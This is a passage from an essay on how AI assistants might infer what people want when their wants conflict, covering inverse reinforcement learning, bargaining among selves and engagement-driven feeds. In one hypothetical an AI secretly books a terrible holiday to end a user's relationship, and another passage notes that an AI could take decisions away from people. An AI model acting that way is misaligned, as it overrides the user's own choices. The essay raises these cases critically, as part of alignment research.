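But the rule leaves many pairs of options unranked. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a customer takes strawberry jam whenever the shop offers only one other flavour, but leaves with nothing when it offers thirty. Because she sometimes chooses strawberry jam over nothing and sometimes does the reverse, the rule doesn't rank the two. She may not want jam, or thirty flavours may be too many to think about.

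Bernheim and Rangel also discuss a case very like the woman's, in which someone chooses one thing in advance and the opposite later. Some people would trust the earlier choice because it was made away from temptation, while others would trust the later one because reward is "properly appreciated only in the moment". Bernheim and Rangel conclude that the pattern of choices can't settle this dispute. If the woman would lock her phone at noon and unlock it at eleven, neither the early night nor the late one is better for her under their rule.

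The rule ranks even fewer options when the benefits are far away. Bernheim and Rangel apply it to people who give extra weight to the present. Suppose such a person counts everything after today at 95% of its value, and otherwise hardly discounts the future. The rule ranks one plan above another for her only if the first plan still wins when we multiply its benefits n days from now by 0.95ⁿ, but multiply all the second plan's later benefits by only 0.95. For the first plan, a benefit ten days away then counts for about 60% of its value, one thirty days away for about 21%, and one a year away for almost nothing. The rule can therefore settle some choices about putting off a chore until the weekend, but very few about saving for retirement.

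The rule could still guide an assistant in the woman's case. If she never stays up until four when she could stop at one, whatever her mood, the rule counts stopping at one as better for her. But staying up until four for a single party could undo this ranking, because one exception counts as much as a hundred. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to leave out some choices, such as those in which someone was confused or misled. Nobody would object to leaving out a ticket she bought because of a misprint. But an economist who left out her choices at eleven would be siding with sleep, and one who left out her choices at noon would be siding with the videos.

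Bernheim explains elsewhere that the framework defines welfare in terms of choice, without relying on underlying objectives. Someone who holds the peer view can therefore accept the rule, and will expect it to leave many pairs of options unranked.

### Four explanations of one night

Inverse reinforcement learning raises the same problem in a form precise enough for mathematicians to prove things about it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person using three things:

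- Her *policy* (π) specifies what she does in every situation she could be in.
- Her *reward function* (R) gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1 for how much she wants it.
- Her *planner* (p) turns the reward function into a policy, and includes all her reasoning, habits and biases.

The three are related by p(R) = π. An AI can observe the policy and has to work backwards to the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann make this easier by assuming that the AI knows the whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so watching her for another year would teach it nothing new.

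At eleven o'clock the woman scrolls. Here are four combinations of a planner and a reward function that produce this result:

| | Reward for scrolling | Reward for going to bed | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented scroller | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Contrarian | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Automaton | 0 | 0 | Ignores the rewards and does what she in fact does |
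| Tempted sleeper | 0.4 | 1 | Takes the action with the highest reward, unless it is late and her phone is in her hand |

Most people would describe the woman as the tempted sleeper. The other three descriptions seem absurd for a human being, but they fit all her behaviour perfectly, not just what she does at eleven. The contented scroller wants to do whatever the woman does in each situation, and that includes what she says. So the contented scroller can get a reward of 1 for saying at noon that she wants an early night, another for scrolling at eleven and another for complaining at breakfast.

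An assistant would find more videos for the contented scroller and send the contrarian and the tempted sleeper to bed. Nothing it did would matter for the automaton.

These are only four of the possibilities. Any reward function will fit if we combine it with a planner that ignores it, so the woman's behaviour is compatible with her wanting only to keep a lighthouse. This is the formal version of Goetz's problem of telling values from errors. Armstrong and Mindermann also compare it to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

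The possible harm is large. An assistant's *regret* is the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it would have got from the best possible behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function will be at least half of the largest regret possible. The assistant could hedge by allowing half an hour of videos, but hedging cannot guarantee a lower regret than this.

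### Why can't we just pick the simplest explanation?

Scientists usually deal with absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. In the reviews that NIPS, a machine-learning conference, published as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one referee thought that the result described so far added little to Everitt's theorem and that the more important contribution was showing that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help.

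Armstrong and Mindermann measure something's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a planner and reward function fit the woman, applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. The automaton adds only a few instructions to the policy, amounting to "ignore the rewards and do this", so it is close to the simplest possible pair. Similar reasoning applies to the contented scroller and the contrarian.

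The tempted sleeper seems to need a longer program, because it has to specify when temptation begins, how strong it is, and whether a bad day makes it worse. It would need similar details for all her other biases. For example, people who have just thought about the last digits of their social security number will pay different amounts for goods depending on the digits, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of her errors would also have to settle which of her choices are errors, and people disagree about that. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied Allais's gambles, they found that people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

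Another difficulty doesn't depend on how complex people's errors are. We can change the sign of every reward in the tempted sleeper example and have the planner change the signs back before it uses them. The behaviour stays the same, and the program is only slightly longer. But sleep now has a reward of −1, which makes it what she wants least. A general preference for simplicity therefore can't reliably distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

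Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. The automaton is fast, since it only runs the policy.

One critic objected that a program for the automaton needs a short way to write down everything the woman would do. Her behaviour comes from a brain, and if the brain really does contain wants and a faulty planner, the shortest description might be "these wants, with this planner". The automaton would then need that description plus an instruction to ignore the rewards, which would make it slightly longer than the tempted sleeper, so the simplest explanation would be the right one. The critic added that we could use Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning against physics, by replacing the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, and few people think this makes simplicity a bad guide to the laws.

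The usual answer is that the tempted sleeper contains more than the woman's behaviour because it also specifies which parts are errors, and nobody has found a simple way to work those out from the behaviour. The critic thinks this assumes the point in dispute. One of the conference's referees also called the assumption strong and unjustified at first, but later found the explanation convincing. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. Another referee complained that the paper had no evidence from actual people, so we can't learn from it how short a description of a person might be.

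Even if the critic is right, the point would help an AI less than it would help a physicist. Adding two minus signs that cancel out does no harm in physics, because a physicist wants predictions and those stay the same. The AI has to extract the reward function by itself, so it could end up with one whose sign is flipped. A very strict preference for short programs might exclude the version with the extra signs. But which version is shorter could depend on whether the programming language makes it easier to ask for the highest number or the lowest.

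The shortest description of a person may also not divide neatly into wants and a planner. If the woman's behaviour comes from stored values, the pull of cues, and habits with no value behind them, a good description would have many parts. Someone would still have to decide which parts an assistant should serve and which it should correct.

### Which assumptions would be enough?

People judge each other's wants every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we must share *normative assumptions* (beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational) that we couldn't have learned by observation alone. For instance, we may assume that people seldom regret something night after night if they really wanted it, or that they mean what they say when they have nothing to gain by lying.

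The assumptions have to rule out many more cases than the three absurd women. Assuming that the woman wants something rules out the automaton, but not someone who is an automaton on weekdays and a contented scroller at weekends. People who share the same assumptions can still be wrong. Liberals agreed with one another about strangers' true selves, and so did conservatives, but the two groups disagreed with each other.

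The assumption that designers most often make is *noisy rationality*, which means that people usually choose what they value most but sometimes slip at random. In the standard version, the odds of choosing videos over bed are

probability of videos ÷ probability of bed = e^(value of videos − value of bed)

If the woman watches videos on nine nights out of ten, the odds are nine to one, and the AI will conclude that she values the videos more by about 2.2 units (the natural logarithm of 9). This method works well enough when mistakes are occasional and random, like pressing the wrong button. But if her late nights are lapses, she is making the same mistake each time, and each one makes the AI more confident that she prefers videos.

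Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman therefore built specific biases into the model. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the system as working out both a person's preferences and her biases, including short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. As a simple example, suppose the woman divides the value of anything in the future by 1 + 0.25 × (hours until it arrives). The videos are worth 4 to her at eleven at night, and a clear head is worth 10 at seven in the morning.

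| When she decides | Videos at eleven | Clear head at seven |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | 4 ÷ 3.75 ≈ 1.1 | 10 ÷ 5.75 ≈ 1.7 |
| Eleven at night | 4 ÷ 1 = 4 | 10 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 |

She plans to sleep but scrolls instead, although her basic values have not changed. An AI that used this model could learn from both decisions, and would conclude that she values a clear head more than the videos.

Another familiar bias would explain the same reversal. Perhaps at noon the woman underestimates how badly she will need an hour to herself, just as workers who have eaten lunch may underestimate how hungry they will be later, and she doesn't discount the future at all. She expects the videos to be worth 4, but by eleven they are worth 12. In that case her plan was a mistake, because the late night is the better choice.

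Behaviour can help us choose between these two models. At eleven tonight, the assistant could ask her to choose between sleep and videos for tomorrow night. If she discounts the future as in the table, she will choose sleep, because tomorrow's videos are a day away. If the problem is that she can't imagine needing the hour of sleep until she feels the need, she will probably choose videos for tomorrow as well. Modelling biases therefore improves on noisy rationality, because it lets an AI test explanations against each other.

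But even if she chooses sleep for tomorrow, the AI still has to assume that her impatience is a fault in her planning and not part of what she wants. We could instead describe her as someone who wants things more when they are close, and put the closeness into the reward function. Both descriptions would predict exactly the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann mention a further danger in correctly identifying the woman's reward function. An AI that has done so, and knows that she is bad at pursuing it, can get more of that reward by taking decisions away from her. Nothing in its calculation will prevent this unless her reward function also includes a wish to run her own life.

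### Could we look inside instead?

An AI doesn't have to rely on behaviour alone to work out what people want, and opposite wants can lead to the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has an excellent hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, which is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice stays in the game. She may want the money and think she will probably win, given the cards. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that she will probably lose.

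If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards, and stay in if it was above 50%. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour, and stay in if it was below 50%. The difference would be obvious, provided that the labels in the code were accurate, for example that the number called "chance of winning" really was one.

Brains have no such labels, so neuroscientists must infer each signal's meaning from what it responds to and what it affects. They have made some progress, and this evidence could rule out the contrarian, since nobody has found anything like a planner that looks for the worst option. Alice's code is easy to interpret because each version pursues only one thing, but the woman's brain contains both the want for sleep and the want for videos, so such evidence is less helpful in her case.

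### Recent work on means and ends

Even if the woman made no mistakes, an AI could still misread her, because people choose many things for what they lead to. She might leave her phone in the kitchen on Sunday night to help her sleep before work, and an AI watching her could conclude that she likes having it there. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, lecture notes, December 2025) explains that the usual methods of learning from people's choices can confuse means with ends, and that even slight confusion can be disastrous.

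He illustrates this with a result by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and himself, due to appear in 2026. An agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state that has no reward. Occasionally it can move to a stepping stone, which gives a reward of −1 for each turn it stays there, and then to a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the ordinary state. If the goal gives a reward of 20 and the agent can reach it about once every hundred turns, its average reward is about 0.2 per turn. Now suppose the AI has seen people heading for the stepping stone and mistakenly assigns it a reward of 1. Staying there forever then appears to earn 1 per turn, about five times as much as pursuing the goal, but the agent actually loses 1 per turn, the worst possible result.

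Something similar happened when researchers trained an AI to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from people's choices between short clips of play. The player has to climb a ladder to get a key, but the AI learned to climb to the top and stay there. Likewise, an assistant that inferred that the woman valued having her phone in the kitchen might remind her all weekend to take it back there.

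As a remedy, Marklund and Van Roy propose that the AI assume people judge a stretch of behaviour partly by how promising the situation is at the end of it. This lets the AI learn separately what people want for its own sake and what they expect to lead to it. But this is another assumption about how people choose, and the AI can't learn it from the choices themselves.

This work matters for the weak form of the peer view, which concerns only conflicts between final wants. If the woman scrolls only to relax, a better way to relax might end the conflict, but it won't if she wants the hour of freedom for its own sake. An AI that can't distinguish means from ends can't identify which kind of conflict she has.

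### If we can't find a true want, is there one?

These results don't prove the peer view. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a person's behaviour alone isn't enough to work out what she truly wants. The peer view is the stronger claim that she has no true want to work out when her final wants conflict.

If you know only that two numbers add up to ten, you can't tell what they are, but that doesn't mean there are no numbers. Similarly, Alice's decision to stay in the poker game doesn't reveal whether she wants the money or Bob, but if her code contains only one of these aims, there is a fact about which it is. Someone who believes in true wants can therefore accept the theorem and say that we need other evidence.

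That person also can't use the theorem to prove there is a true want. Someone may have written down "ten" without adding anything up. Similarly, we can always describe the woman as a reward function combined with a planner, but we could describe an automaton the same way, so a description that fits doesn't show that she has a single set of wants behind everything she does.

The difference affects what an assistant should do when it is unsure what the woman wants. If she has a true want that her behaviour doesn't reveal, the assistant should keep an open mind and look for better evidence, perhaps by asking her different questions or helping her try a week of early nights. If both wants are final and neither has priority, it could watch her for another hundred nights and learn only how often she acts on each.

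## If no want has priority, how could an AI weigh them?

Suppose the peer view is right about the woman, and she wants both the sleep and the videos for their own sake. Her assistant still has to choose what to do at eleven o'clock, because if it does nothing, the next video will load. With no true want to find, it could look for a reasonable way to combine the wants she has. Committees and trading partners often combine conflicting wants, and most proposals for combining one person's wants borrow their methods.

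### Could her wants take a vote?

Say that three of the woman's wants matter tonight. She wants to rest, she wants some time of her own, and she wants to be a good sister to someone whose messages she hasn't answered. She can go to bed, watch videos or answer the messages, and each want ranks the three options differently:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want for rest | Bed | Videos | Messages |
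| Want for free time | Videos | Messages | Bed |
| Want to be a good sister | Messages | Bed | Videos |

The rankings are plausible enough. Family news keeps her awake longer than videos do, so messages are worst for her rest. She is also more patient with her sister after a good night's sleep, so bed ranks above videos in the last row.

Bed beats videos by two votes to one, and videos beat messages by two to one, but messages beat bed by two to one. Each want's ranking is consistent, and the circle appears only when we combine the rankings. The Marquis de Condorcet described such circles in elections in 1785.

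The assistant could hold two rounds, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. Whichever option is left out of the first round then wins. For example, if the assistant starts with bed against videos, messages win. The assistant would therefore decide the result by choosing the order, even though it would seem to be only counting votes.

A better voting method won't entirely remove the problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can always avoid circles and also meet a few modest conditions, including that no single voter decides everything. Rankings also leave out how much is at stake for each want. The table would look the same even if the messages were trivial and the need for rest desperate.

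### Could the assistant add them up?

If every option had a score for each want, the assistant could add the scores and choose the option with the highest total. But the scores would need a common scale, so that a point of rest was worth the same as a point of free time. The strength of her impulses won't provide one, because people can care a great deal about something without feeling a strong urge. Asking what she would pay for each won't work either if she would pay more for sleep when asked at noon but more for videos when asked at eleven at night.

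Even a common scale might not lead to a compromise. Suppose she has two hours, between eleven and one, to split between sleep and videos, and each minute of either scores one point. If the assistant gives one even slightly more weight than the other, the highest total comes from spending both hours on it. With equal weights, every split scores the same. A sum can favour a compromise if each extra minute is worth less than the one before, but the compromise then depends on how quickly the value falls as well as on the weights.

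### What would the noon self and the night self agree to?

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to divide things between two parties without measuring their gains on a common scale. Each party has a *fallback*, which is what it gets if there is no agreement. The solution is the agreement with the largest product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks. Doubling the numbers for one party's gains doubles every product, so the solution stays the same.

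Imagine the woman at noon and the woman at night as two people dividing the 120 minutes. The noon self gets 120 − x and has a fallback of d₁. The night self gets x and has a fallback of d₂. We want the x that maximises

(120 − x − d₁) × (x − d₂)

The two gains always add up to 120 − d₁ − d₂, whatever x is. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal, so 120 − x − d₁ = x − d₂, which gives

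x = (120 − d₁ + d₂) ÷ 2

The answer depends on what would happen without an agreement:

| Without an agreement | d₁ | d₂ | Minutes of videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| She dithers until one, neither sleeping nor enjoying anything | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Her phone is in the kitchen, and she lies awake for an hour before sleeping | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Her phone is in her hand, and she scrolls until one | 0 | 120 | 120 |
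| The assistant locks her phone, and she sleeps at once | 120 | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, one side can already take everything, so there is nothing to bargain over and the formula returns the fallback.

The second row gives the same half hour of videos that the assistant might have offered as a compromise, but only because the phone is in the kitchen. She wants the same things in all four rows, so the result of bargaining depends on how much power each want already has. Someone who doubts that the stronger want should prevail will also doubt the result.

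The assistant also can't treat the fallbacks as facts it has observed about her, because whether she is in the third row or the fourth depends mainly on what the assistant would do if the two selves disagreed. Its designers could set both fallbacks to 0 because that seems fair, but then the answer would come from their idea of fairness, and the bargaining would only be a way to calculate it.

### Hot, Cold and Ego

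An economic model gives the job of dividing things up to a separate part of the person. Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2025), in *Allocation among multiple selves*, describe someone with three sub-selves. *Hot* is impulsive, *Cold* takes a broader view, and *Ego* divides a budget between them. There is an ordinary good and a temptation good, such as chocolate or a trip to Capri. Hot and Cold both like both goods, but Hot will give up more of the ordinary good to get the temptation. Since they share a body, each enjoys whatever the other buys. Ego cares only about how well off the other two are, and maximises

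γ × (Cold's payoff) + (1 − γ) × (Hot's payoff)

where γ is a weight between 0 and 1.

Liu and colleagues prove that Ego always chooses a division that leaves both Hot and Cold short of what each would have chosen alone. They also find, to their surprise, that Hot then buys only the temptation good and Cold buys only the ordinary good.

The budget could be time instead of money, so we can apply the figures from their worked example to the woman's two hours. If Cold controlled the whole evening, it would spend 40% of it on videos, or 48 minutes. Hot would spend 70%, or 84 minutes. With equal weights, Ego does best by giving Hot about 65 minutes and Cold the other 55. Hot then spends its whole share on videos and Cold spends its whole share on sleep, because each already gets more of the other activity than it would have chosen.

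An AI that learned from Hot's behaviour would conclude that Hot cares about nothing but videos, and it would make the opposite mistake about Cold, even though the two disagree about only 36 minutes. Similarly, the woman may rule out all videos at noon partly because she expects to watch some anyway, and an assistant that took her at her word would overestimate the conflict. But the proof is about idealised selves, and real people may not work like this.

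It also takes the weight γ as given. An assistant that played the part of Ego would have to get γ from somewhere, and the weight a person actually uses may not be stable. Liu and colleagues mention a study by Laurens Cherchye and others in which people's purchases of healthy food declined from January to December. Cherchye's team explained this with a model in which the weight on the healthy self changes over time. An assistant that learned γ in January would be strict all year, while one that learned it in December would be lenient, and it isn't obvious which weight is right.

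The model is closely related to Nash's bargaining solution. If Ego maximizes the sum of the logarithms of Hot's and Cold's gains over some baseline, with equal weights, the result is the Nash bargain between them. This removes the need to choose a weight, but someone then has to choose the baseline.

### How can successive selves bargain?

Hot and Cold can respond to each other because they are both present at once, but the noon self has gone by eleven at night. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, who named picoeconomics and based it on his work on hyperbolic discounting, built his account of willpower around this problem. He saw a person as a series of selves, each in control for a while and each giving extra weight to rewards that are close. These selves can't negotiate, but each can predict what the later ones will do, and its best evidence is what it does now. If the woman stays up tonight,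 she has less reason to believe that she will go to bed on time tomorrow. Tonight's choice sets a precedent, so she is in effect choosing between a series of late nights and a series of nights when she goes to bed on time.

We can see why this might help by extending the earlier example of hyperbolic discounting from one night to three. At eleven tonight, the videos and the clear heads count for this much:

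| | Videos | Clear head the next morning |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Tomorrow night | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| The night after | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Total | 4.9 | 5.1 |

She prefers the videos if she thinks only about tonight, but she prefers sleep if she believes that tonight's choice will settle all three nights, even though she is judging at eleven with the phone in her hand. Reaching that second answer doesn't require overruling the night self or comparing its payoffs with those of the noon self.

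She can easily break such a bargain by deciding that tonight is an exception because it is Friday or she has had an awful day. An assistant could help by pointing out that she made an exception on nine of the last ten nights. But that wouldn't be neutral, since grouping nights together always favors whichever reward comes later. Ainslie warned that people can become trapped by their personal rules. If the woman never allowed an exception, she might go years with hardly an evening to herself.

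### A mind without a chairman

The argument for the peer view drew on Kaj Sotala's model, which has no Ego in charge. In the *Sequence introduction* to his essays, Sotala calls the ordinary picture of a person as one agent with beliefs and goals a "leaky abstraction". Programmers use this term for a simplification that works until the details it hides start to matter. He builds his alternative from neuroscience, psychotherapy and meditation.

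*Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* describes the brain's subsystems as sending bids for or against an action to the basal ganglia, a region that helps select what we do. A strong bid suppresses its rivals until one action wins. Bids about immediate survival usually carry more weight than those about creative exploration, but the weights change with the situation, so no subsystem always prevails.

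Some of the heaviest bids come from what Sotala calls *protectors*, which try to prevent a repeat of something that once went badly. In his example, Eric grows up in a home where it is unsafe to disagree, and learns to say yes to everything. As an adult he has no time for himself, so he starts avoiding people who might ask him for things. When that isn't enough, he becomes exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for not doing what he promised. Each protector deals with a problem that the previous one caused or left unsolved, but the overall result is terrible.

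Sotala also describes his habit of looking at his phone when bored. He thinks letting his mind wander is usually more valuable, but he sometimes finds an article on the phone that gives him a new idea, and the phone is an excellent way to escape uncomfortable thoughts. He concludes that people fail to break such habits because some of their subsystems remain unconvinced that the change would be better.

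This suggests that an assistant could do something gentler than divide up the minutes. It could help the woman try a week of early nights with a free hour at eight, so she can test her distrust of early nights against experience. That would help only if part of the conflict comes from wrongly predicting what early nights would be like.

The model is less useful as a source of weights. Sotala writes that evolution and culture selected them to maximise genetic fitness on average, and as we have seen, the effect that made evolution favour a desire needn't be what the person wants. There is also a danger of assuming that whatever a person does is what the system as a whole judged best. If the woman is still scrolling at one, that explanation only restates what happened. An assistant that copied the weights in her brain would keep her evenings as they are now.

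### What should the assistant align with?

Jan Kulveit, who works on AI alignment, thinks researchers too often ask how to align an AI with a person as if the person were already aligned with herself. He listed four possible targets for alignment in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018). He and a colleague gave a simpler list of three in *The self-unalignment problem* (2023).

The AI could align with what the person expresses, including what she asks for and approves of. The advantage is that she can see what it is acting on. But it would ignore any of her wants that were outweighed by others, and the easiest way for a capable AI to satisfy a request may be to change her. If she asks for help to be more productive at work, it could make her care less about her friends, her family and art. The earlier essay adds that the part of us that talks is busy following social rules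 and justifying what we do, so an AI that listened only to that part might learn society's values more than hers.

Asking more questions doesn't solve this, because the choice of question favors some parts of a person over others. Without saying anything false, an assistant could lead the woman to choose sleep by asking "How do you want to feel in tomorrow's meeting?" or the videos by asking "Have you had any time to yourself today?"

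The AI could instead find out what each part of a person wants and combine the parts better than the person does. *The self-unalignment problem* gives the example of a man who asks an AI to find a nice holiday destination for him and his partner. The AI works out that he stays in the relationship only because he is afraid of living alone, and that he would leave if he reflected on it for long enough, so it books somewhere horrible to cause the break-up. The AI may be right about all his fears and wishes, but he has not decided to leave, and it has made that decision for him.

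Some improved methods also have unwelcome side effects. The essay discusses a theorem by Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs so efficiently that none could do better without another doing worse. Over time, such a machine must give priority to whichever party's beliefs best predict what the machine observes. Kulveit and his colleague find this "somewhat cruel". At eleven, the woman always believes that she will stop after twenty minutes, and is always wrong. An assistant that followed Critch's rule would give her want for free time less and less influence, even though her bad forecasts don't reduce her need for a free hour.

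The remaining option is to model the whole person, including all her parts and how they settle their conflicts, and let that model guide the AI. This seems the most faithful option for someone if no want has priority. But if the AI gives the model more computing power than a brain has, some parts may grow faster than others. The want for "an hour that feels like mine" might lose influence only because it is much harder to define and measure than "eight hours of sleep."

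The fourth option in the 2018 essay is to tell the AI to try to do what the person wants and let it work out what that means. Kulveit doubts that there is a single answer for someone in conflict with herself.

These options run into much the same difficulties as Dai's three answers about the master and the slave.

### Can a craving bargain?

A more optimistic commenter on Kulveit's 2018 essay said that aligning an AI with a mind would not be too hard if the mind really were a collection of agents, each with consistent goals, and we could find a reasonable way to divide things fairly between them. Bargaining theory was made for such agents, but the parts of a person may be nothing like them.

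Something can influence what a person does without being able to bargain, just as the wind affects where a boat goes. To bargain, a party has to prefer some offers to others and be able to refuse. The woman's want for free time might qualify, since she can plan for it and would settle for Thursday evenings, but a habit that consists only of repetition can't accept a compromise. Sotala allows that the parts may be passive, and might only be sets of beliefs that a single system uses one at a time. The evidence on whether the brain contains separate systems doesn't rule this out.

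An assistant could still use Nash's formula to compromise between her wants, even if they never bargained with each other. But the formula appeals to real parties because each does at least as well under it as by refusing a deal. If there are no parties who could refuse, we need another reason to use it.

It is also unclear how many parts to count. So far, sleep has had one representative. We could just as well say that she wants to be alert in the meeting, to be patient with her sister and to protect her health, and give each of these wants a seat of its own. With all the fallbacks at zero, we would then maximise

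(120 − x)³ × x

and the answer drops from 60 minutes of videos to 30. If we divide the want for videos into three instead, and leave sleep with one seat, the answer rises to 90. Nothing about her has changed except our description. We could try to count only wants that could conflict with one another, but even her patience and her health could conflict on some other evening.

The most serious objection is that some parts may have no claim to be served. A patient whose Parkinson's drugs make him want to gamble wouldn't be grateful to an assistant that set aside a fair share of his pension for gambling. Bargaining also gives more to a craving that can cause more trouble. In the second row of the earlier table, the woman lies awake for an hour without her phone, then sleeps, and the bargain allows 30 minutes of videos. If her craving were strong enough to keep her awake until one, the noon self's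 fallback would fall from 60 to 0, and the bargain would allow 60 minutes because the craving had become more unpleasant.

An AI could have reason to leave the craving out even if, as the peer view says, nobody has a criterion for which wants are truly hers. The peer view claims only that no want is more truly hers than another, and there are other reasons to serve a want or refuse it. Doctors can say that gambling is ruining a patient and that he has asked for help, without denying that the urge is his. The patient can also suffer or be treated unfairly, and there is little reason to think that his urge can. If it can't, nobody owes a craving fair treatment, and an assistant has to consider what giving in or holding out would do to the patient.

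That makes the weighing more honest, but also makes it a judgement about what is good for someone, which people can dispute. An assistant that made this judgement for every want would no longer be combining that person's wants.

### Does she have a reason to become more coherent?

The assistant's job would be easier if the woman's wants were consistent, and there is a well-known argument that they should be. *Why Subagents?* summarises theorems according to which a system either acts as if it were maximising a single utility function or wastes resources.

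The circular vote among the three wants shows how the waste could happen. Suppose the woman plans to go to bed, and each change of plan takes her a minute. A majority of her wants favors messages over bed, so she picks up the phone to answer them. A majority favors videos over messages, so she opens the app. A majority also favors bed over videos, so after three minutes she is back to her first plan. After forty rounds she has used the two hours without sleeping, watching a video or writing to her sister.

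Going round in circles serves none of her wants, so she has a reason to stop even without ranking them. She could do that by refusing to change plans unless the change was no worse for any of her wants. She would then have what *Why Subagents?* calls incomplete preferences, since for many pairs of options she would prefer neither. She would waste nothing, though where she ended up would depend heavily on which plan she started with. The argument gives her no reason to settle on sleep rather than videos, because either would end the circle.

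Becoming coherent will also probably favor some of her wants over others. A comment on *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* describes someone who wakes up feeling terrible after a party. His wish to be productive gives him a reason to take steps to make sure he doesn't drink again. His wish for fun isn't about the future, so it gives him no reason to prevent those steps. In theory the wish to be productive should eventually win, but people go on drinking for years, perhaps because friends and advertising renew the wish for fun, or because partying has become part of who they are.

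If an assistant helped the woman keep every resolution she made at noon, her want for sleep might permanently override the wants that compete with it, which willpower usually can't achieve. Kulveit suspected that when a mind is under pressure to become consistent, one part might similarly take control and eliminate the parts that oppose it. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), he says that some people seem to live under an "internal dictatorship", with many of their motives suppressed, and that he would rather have his own desires cooperate. He would like a mathematical theory for determining when a whole is being kind to its parts, but he doesn't think anyone has one yet.

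Suppressing a want may not get rid of it, either. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* describes Bob, a vegan whose family cooks him chicken for Christmas. If he eats it, he may feel guilty and give money to an animal charity. If he refuses, he may spend the rest of the visit being especially grateful. Either way, the want he didn't act on still affects what he does. People often manage conflicts this way, acting on each want in turn without deciding which matters more. The woman could do the same with two late nights a week.

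If anyone makes her wants more consistent, it should be her, but her decision would depend on when she made it. The assistant could describe a possible change at noon and again at eleven, and help with it only if she agreed both times. She might well accept a free hour at eight in exchange for an earlier bedtime, and she would probably refuse a permanent lock. This rule is biased toward her current evenings, which suit the videos better than sleep, because nothing changes unless she agrees both times. But she can revise the rule, and it stops the assistant from helping to eliminate one want just because she favors the other at that moment.

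She may also decide to stay as she is. Kulveit thinks it would be safer to align AI with people who are aligned with themselves, and he is probably right. That gives designers a reason to want more consistent users, but it gives the woman much less reason to change if she is content to plan early nights and sometimes skip them.

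## What happens when AI systems act on one kind of want?

Most systems that decide what people see next rely on whichever sign of wanting is easiest to collect, rather than on people's answers about what they want. For social media feeds this sign is mainly attention, and for chatbots it is often approval. Companies have relied on both for years, so there is some evidence about the results.

### Can a feed hold your attention and leave you no better off?

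At a party, you eat nearly a whole bowl of crisps without thinking. Your host could conclude that you love crisps and refill the bowl, but you may be hoping he moves it out of reach. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to argue that a platform can serve people badly even if its owners only want to make them happy, because the owners may assume that people who stay longer must be getting more out of it.

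Their mathematical model divides a user into two parts. System 1 is impulsive, and if a video appeals to it, the next one starts before the user has thought about it. System 2 looks ahead, but it decides whether to continue only when system 1 isn't interested. Four numbers describe the feed:

- v is what system 2 gets from an average video while it is still interested.
- W is what it would get from spending the same time on something else.
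- q is the chance, after each video, that system 2 wants another.
- p is the chance that a video appeals to system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

On average,

videos watched = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net benefit to system 2 = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the videos that system 2 wanted. The second covers the videos that the user watches after system 2 has had enough, each of which costs her the W she could have had elsewhere. Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1:

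| | q | p | Videos watched | Net benefit to system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Videos that stay interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Moreish videos | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish videos | 0.9 | 0.909 | 20 | 0 |

The user watches twenty videos in both the second and last rows, so the platform can't tell from the length of her sessions whether it has doubled her benefit or removed it. If the videos become any more moreish, her net benefit falls below zero and she stops opening the app. The owners would see her watch more and more, then suddenly quit.

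Moreishness isn't always harmful. If the videos that are hardest to stop watching are also more worth watching, a moderate increase in moreishness can leave users better off, judged by their system 2 preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such a feed to salad, which a host can safely refill.

The net benefit in the table counts only what system 2 gets from the videos, although system 1 gets something from them too. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the user could be described as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, and say they chose to treat system 2's as her "actual" preferences. Someone who holds the peer view can accept all the mathematics and still say that the evening in the last row satisfied one want and left the other no better off. That is still a reason to change the feed, but it doesn't show that the user was mistaken in wanting the videos.

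### What did Twitter users say they wanted?

We need data from a real platform, not just a model, to know how much engagement and stated preferences differ there. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured this difference on Twitter, now called X. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them, such as by replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes.

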